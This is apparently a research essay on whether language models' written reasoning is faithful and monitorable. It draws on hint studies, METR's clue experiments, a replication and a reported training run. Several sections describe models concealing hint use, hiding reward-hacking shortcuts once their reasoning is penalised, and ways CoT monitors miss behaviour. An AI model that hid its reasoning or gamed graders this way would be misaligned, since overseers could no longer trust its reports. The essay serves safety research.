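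The activations contain enough of the input for this shortcut to work. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then asked an ordinary Llama model the same questions about the reconstruction. The ordinary model also averaged 64%. A good score on these questions therefore can't rule out that LIT reconstructs the text, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

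For a stricter test, the researchers taught a target model facts that the describer had never seen, such as the favourite foods and drinks of invented people. When both the people and the answers were made up, LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong. When the people had names typical of their countries, LIT identified the country 72% of the time, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts among the people.

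The total failure might be partly because the facts were hard to find in the activations. In a version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The describer had learned about the invented people and the target had not, so a faithful description could not have contained the answers. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these could be lucky guesses, but Li and colleagues conclude that the describer was reporting its own knowledge.

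A similar test exists for Activation Oracles, a newer kind of describer trained on a wider range of tasks. Their developers fine-tune a target model to hold information that is absent from its prompt, such as biographical facts or a secret word, and ask the oracle to recover it. An oracle that only reconstructs the prompt would fail this test, though it could pass the currency questions. The test still needs a text-only baseline, because if the target's text contains hints about the secret word, any reader could guess it. A correct answer shows that the target's activations reveal the information, but not that the target used it to choose what to say.

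### Why two measures can disagree

Even with perfect labels and no measurement error, two measures can rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a small example, adapted here to words. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four words, A, B, C and D. Removing only A lowers the score by 12, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1. Three explanations each give every word a weight, and each explanation treats the two words with the highest weights as the most important.

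| Explanation | Weights for A, B, C, D | Top two words | Score with only those words | Score without those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 6 | 1 |

Explanation 1 does best on a measure called infidelity, which tests whether the weights predict the effect of removing each word, because it predicts all four effects exactly. Explanation 2 does best on sufficiency, which measures how much of the score remains when only the top words are kept. Explanation 3 does best on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score falls when those words are removed.

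The measures test different claims that the explanation could be making, so none of them is wrong. The claim could be that each word has a certain effect, that the chosen words are enough, or that the model needs them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but that this requirement leaves open what the claim is. Anyone designing a measure has to settle that by choosing which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

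The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. US lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse credit, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points, so applicants may not learn from the notice which change would help most, even if it is accurate about shares of responsibility.

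Shanklin and colleagues analyze only explanations that weight or select parts of the input, but tests of written reasoning differ in a similar way. Filler-token and step-removal tests check whether the model needs the text, while simulatability tests check whether someone else can predict the answer from it. A model that writes down its method accurately but could also solve the problem without writing may pass a simulatability test and fail the others. This is one possible explanation for the reversed result in FaithCoT-Bench.

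Diagnosticity can't show which claim a measure should test, because we already assume an answer when we choose the pairs. For example, the two explanations for opening the red door name the same door and differ only in the purpose they give. A measure that replaces "red" with "blue" and records which door the agent opens would therefore probably score them equally. Its diagnosticity on such pairs would then be zero, although it could be an excellent test of whether the agent uses the colour word.

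## What carries over to models whose computation is unknown

Small networks with known plans are useful to developers only if they reveal something about large models that nobody understands. Suppose that a test reliably picked out the faithful explanations from networks known to run either the BabyAI bot's plan or the key-first plan. To trust the same test on a commercial language model, a developer would need three premises:

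1. The method identified faithful reasoning where researchers knew the answer.
2. The new model resembles the known case in the respects that the method relies on.
3. The new model's training did not alter the link between its words and its computation.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. The third could count as part of the second, but it needs its own check because further training can change the link while the model's architecture, vocabulary and tasks stay the same.

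So far, the first premise has little support. Researchers know every step of some networks' computation, but those networks can't write explanations. In models that can, the measures researchers tried often did no better than chance. Even if a measure succeeded, the result would apply only to the kind of claim tested.

### Methods, scores and general conclusions

How much the other two premises matter depends on what the developer wants to transfer. A method such as editing a sentence and rerunning the model requires only that the model accept edited text, so researchers can use it almost anywhere, but the results may need a different interpretation. A handwritten sentence is a natural edit for the BabyAI agent but was not for Macar and colleagues' language models, so the same procedure can detect dependence on the text in one model and miss it in another.

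Numerical scores transfer much less well. The 73.8% success rate of Zhu and colleagues' edits comes from one small model, one task and one way of choosing edits, so it is no reason to expect the same rate in a larger model, even on the same multiplications.

Whether a general conclusion carries over to other models depends on what it claims. One example is enough to show that a network can write a correct plan without using it. But the claim that reward training makes written reasoning less reliable needs a pattern across many models, and the maze experiments alone produced both a large fall in trace validity and a slight rise.

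### How a language model differs from the BabyAI agent

The most obvious difference is vocabulary. A program can compare the BabyAI agent's formulaic sentences with the bot's plan, but a language model can express the same idea in many ways, or only hint at it. Someone has to interpret the text before comparing it with anything, and may get it wrong.

Language models also have more processes running in parallel than Hu and Clune's agent, whose sentences reach the Action Generator through a single input that a researcher can overwrite. In a language model, one network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and information can travel between them along many pathways. The extra pathways complicate negative results more than positive ones. If an edit to the text changes the answer in the predicted way, the answer depends on the text, even if there are other pathways. If an edit to the activations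 changes nothing, the rest of the network may have compensated, as perhaps happened when Arghal and colleagues copied single layers.

The BabyAI agent learned all its sentences from the bot, but a pretrained language model has also learned from an enormous number of explanations by people. It can therefore describe the schoolbook method of addition whether or not it adds that way. Pretraining may also change experimental results. For example, the swapped maze traces helped the small models but had no real benefit for the pretrained Qwen3-8B.

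The last difference is whether the model learned its reasoning by imitating a teacher or through rewards. The main danger with imitation is that the reasoning text has no effect on the answer. If the model is rewarded for correct answers, it may also come to use words with hidden meanings, which deleting the text would not reveal. A deletion test that worked on models trained by imitation would therefore need another check, such as rewording the text, before anyone relied on it for a model trained with rewards.

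### Planted hints as partial ground truth

Researchers can partly check the second premise on the new model by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with an added remark such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If the model switches to A, the remark probably caused the switch, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the remark's influence.

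This is only partial ground truth, because we know what influenced the answer but not the computation that produced it. The model might have accepted the professor's answer outright, built an argument backwards from it, or recalled different facts because of it. Reasoning that leaves out the professor omits a cause of the answer in all three cases, but reasoning that mentions the professor could still describe the wrong process.

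Many later studies follow the design of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that study used six kinds of hint and found that when a hint influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The rate also depends on which text researchers examine. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their final answers. The gap may also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out more of everything. Either way, a rate measured on the full reasoning does not apply to a product that shows only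 the answer.

Researchers may not even know whether a hint influenced the answer. If the hint gives the right answer, a model that failed without it may succeed with it by luck. The evaluation organization METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same difficult science questions, without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A researcher who had added a hint before the second attempt could have mistaken those 16 for hidden uses of the hint. Hinting at a wrong answer reduces this problem, since a model is less likely to choose that particular answer by chance.

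### How the choice of classifier changes the result

With thousands of answers to check, researchers usually have a program or another language model decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, March 2026) applied three such classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, in which the 12 models had changed their answers to match a wrong hint. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases where the search found nothing. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

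The three classifiers judged the reasoning faithful in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases. The gap between the last two varied greatly with the kind of hint. (The table omits the word search because its published rates for each kind of hint do not average to its overall rate.)

| Hint | Cases | Search plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone favours an answer (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
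| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The answer is in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer comes from unethical access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The answer is in the grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

On the sycophancy hints, the two classifiers agreed in 56.5% of cases, which is hardly better than chance. If each had assigned its labels at random but at its own overall rate, they would have agreed in

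0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 53.7%

of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06. The disagreement also ran almost entirely one way. The search with three models accepted 883 texts that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only 2 that the other classifier rejected.

A typical disputed text mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that after careful analysis the model also arrived at B. The word search accepts this text because it mentions the professor, while Claude rejects it because it presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, since one measures whether the text mentions the opinion and the other measures whether it says the answer depended on it. For faithfulness, the stricter reading seems better here. The model gave a different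 answer without the professor's remark, so a text that credits independent analysis probably misdescribes what happened. But Claude is not always the stricter judge. It generously accepted a reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgment of metadata.

Rankings also changed with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search with three models but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with one classifier and 74.8% with the other, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, although that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model. No human labels exist to show which classifier is most accurate. A developer can still apply the method to a new model, but the score is comparable with an earlier one only if the classifier, hints and prompts are the same.

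### Hints that take work to use

A model can use the professor's hint without any calculation, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Many behaviors that worry developers, such as planning sabotage, would take more work. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore tested whether models reveal more when a clue is harder to use.

METR replaced multiple-choice questions with 199 difficult mathematics problems whose answers are positive integers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. For each of three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B), it kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues. Some gave the answer directly, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002.

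To measure how hard a clue was for a model, METR showed it 100 variations of the clue on its own and had it answer each one immediately. If the model was right at most 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning. It excluded clues that the model could not reliably solve even with written reasoning.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem after all.

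This result depends on METR's relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that claims to have dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7, passes the relaxed test because its text contains the calculation. It fails the strict test, which requires it to acknowledge the clue. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also manually reviewed only the runs that a language model, o3, had flagged, so the three exclude any that o3 wrongly passed.

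METR also tested whether o3 could tell that a model had used a clue when o3 saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that did not. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues that the models could use without writing anything, even though the text was often unfaithful in those cases. The detector also worked when specialists designed prompts to make the models hide their steps, partly because the resulting text looked so odd.

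At these rates, the detector's alarms would be less reliable where the behavior is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag 376 of the 9,900 others, so about one alarm in five would be right. The two groups of runs in METR's test also had different prompts and problems of different difficulty, and the detector may have picked up on those differences. METR acknowledges that the clues were artificial, that it had told the models to use them, and that prompting may not bring out a model's full ability to hide its reasoning. Training might bring out more of that ability.

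### The October 2026 replication

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in a parallel study, but tested only Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) repeated that study's main experiment on eleven models from six families and extended it. It did not repeat METR's experiment, so its numbers are not directly comparable with METR's.

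Each model answered 60 science questions that it could usually or at least sometimes get right without help. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in the question's metadata. A complex hint gave a rule that the model had to calculate to find the wrong answer. The researchers measured hidden influence as

Δ = share of answers that silently follow the hint − share that match the hinted answer with no hint present.

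For example, if a model silently follows the hint on 43% of questions but would choose the same wrong option 5% of the time without it, Δ is 0.38.

With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5 (0.05). The largest value was 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning almost always mentioned doing so. Three open-weight models showed little difference between simple and complex hints because they rarely followed either kind without mentioning it.

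The fall has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't tell which is right. A model may be unable to work out a complex hint without writing out the steps, or it may be less likely to follow a suspicious hint once it has to reason about it. Only the first would stop a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

Dhoot and colleagues then measured how much each model needed its written reasoning by subtracting its accuracy when it answered immediately from its accuracy when it could write first. They used five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. Most of the models needed to write to multiply large numbers, but writing improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without writing first, but gpt-oss-120b could not.

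A task that forces one model to reason in writing may therefore not force another to. This seriously limits how far METR's result transfers, because METR tested models from 2025 and more capable models can do more without writing. The finding that hard clues leave a visible record may carry over, but researchers have to establish again which clues are hard for each new model. The finding also fits the theorem by He and colleagues, which guarantees dependence on the text only for tasks that a model can't compute in a single pass.

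Yet the models also tended to mention using the puzzles when they could have solved them silently. For every combination of model and puzzle type, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 30%, and it did not rise where writing was less necessary. This is encouraging, but it suggests the models write partly out of habit. The task does not require this habit, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that further training could remove it.

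### When training changes the link

Google has reported a case where training appears to have done that. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to satisfy the grader without properly doing the task, often called reward hacking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

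According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more frequent in the solutions. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, it also increased by 26%.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
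| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A developer who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would have seen a 10% improvement while the behavior became more common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at roughly the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, and the features of a solution are only an indirect sign of a shortcut. The model may have reasoned as before but stopped writing about shortcuts, or it may have moved towards shortcuts that needed no written planning. Either way, a monitor calibrated at the start of the run would have missed far more by the end.

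A developer can't ensure that the third premise holds just by exempting the reasoning from penalties. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy environments in which language models received a penalty only for their final output. When the penalty discouraged the models from admitting to a form of cheating in that output, they also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. According to the note, the same would probably happen in more realistic settings.

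Ordinary training can also change what a model reveals. Dhoot and colleagues used simple hints on 100 questions to test OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, at four stages of training. After training on examples of reasoning, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and said it would give the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The final stage, with rewards for answers that a program could check, reduced hint-following further but did not restore the openness.

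In this model, the written reasoning became less open during preference training, before the stage with rewards for correct answers. Dhoot and colleagues don't generalize beyond this one family of models and one set of questions. But the result shows that a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next, even when both have the same architecture and pretraining.

### Faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring

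METR's detector worked well on text that was often unfaithful, which raises the question of whether developers need faithfulness at all. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) uses two case studies to argue that neither faithfulness nor monitorability is evidence for the other. Monitorability means that a particular monitor can use the text and the answer to detect a particular behavior.

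In the first, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority judgment matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted an explanation of a memory overflow that could not occur.

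In the second, the same DeepSeek model changed its answers after a remark about an expert's opinion. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases into changed and unchanged answers, but all seven attempts to find a compact location in the network that controlled the effect failed.

The first study shows that a monitor can have everything it needs and still fail for lack of competence. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can fail on faithful text, because the researchers did not establish that the text was faithful. The difference between the chosen direction and the random ones was borderline statistically significant, and a classifier that used only the text predicted the reasoning steps about as well as their probes did. In the second study, Li and colleagues point out that a rule based only on the final answer would also have sorted all 22 cases correctly, so the monitor's success is not evidence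 of anything about the reasoning text.

The distinction between faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring does not depend on these experiments. The text of a commentator attached to a BabyAI agent, for example, would be useful for monitoring but unfaithful. A model could also faithfully write out an analysis that is too difficult for its monitor to check. A developer may need only an accurate warning to stop a forbidden action, but needs faithful text to learn why the model chose that action or to predict what it will do when the usual signs are missing.

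Li and colleagues expect better monitors to change their first result, but a better monitor would not make the text more faithful. Better monitors would also be harder to evaluate. Once they surpass human experts, researchers can no longer validate them against human labels and will need another check, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

### What a report of a transferred result should state

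Li and colleagues propose that researchers making a claim about written reasoning should state which property it concerns, which text they examined, and whether each link in the argument is supported, unsupported or assumed. They call a conclusion licensed if evidence supports every link it requires, and conditionally licensed if some links are assumed but none has failed a test. Young adds that researchers should publish their classifier's full instructions and give a range of results from more than one classifier.

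The table applies these recommendations to a developer who wants to rely on METR's clue study for a new model.

| What to state | In METR's study | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The text shows the main steps or mentions the clue | Whether this is the property that the intended use requires |
| Text examined | The model's reasoning before its answer | Whether the monitor will receive the same text or a summary |
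| Source of ground truth | Problems that the model failed ten times without a clue | Problems that the new model also fails |
| Classifier | o3, with manual review of the runs it flagged | Results from a second classifier with a different standard |
| Condition for the result | The model could not use the clue without writing | The new model's accuracy when it answers immediately |
| Training | Three models as released in 2025 | Any penalties on the reasoning or the output, and a new test after further training |
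| Frequency of the behavior | Artificially high, because the prompt demanded it | The expected frequency in use, and the resulting share of false alarms |

Without the last column, the developer has a method to try on the new model but no reason to expect three failures in 21,272 runs or a detection rate of 99.3%. The developer could use that column to justify saying that the monitor detects the use of such clues in this version of the model. The developer would still need an assumed link to claim that the text describes how the model computed its answer, because METR's ground truth covers only whether a model used the clue, not what happened inside the network.
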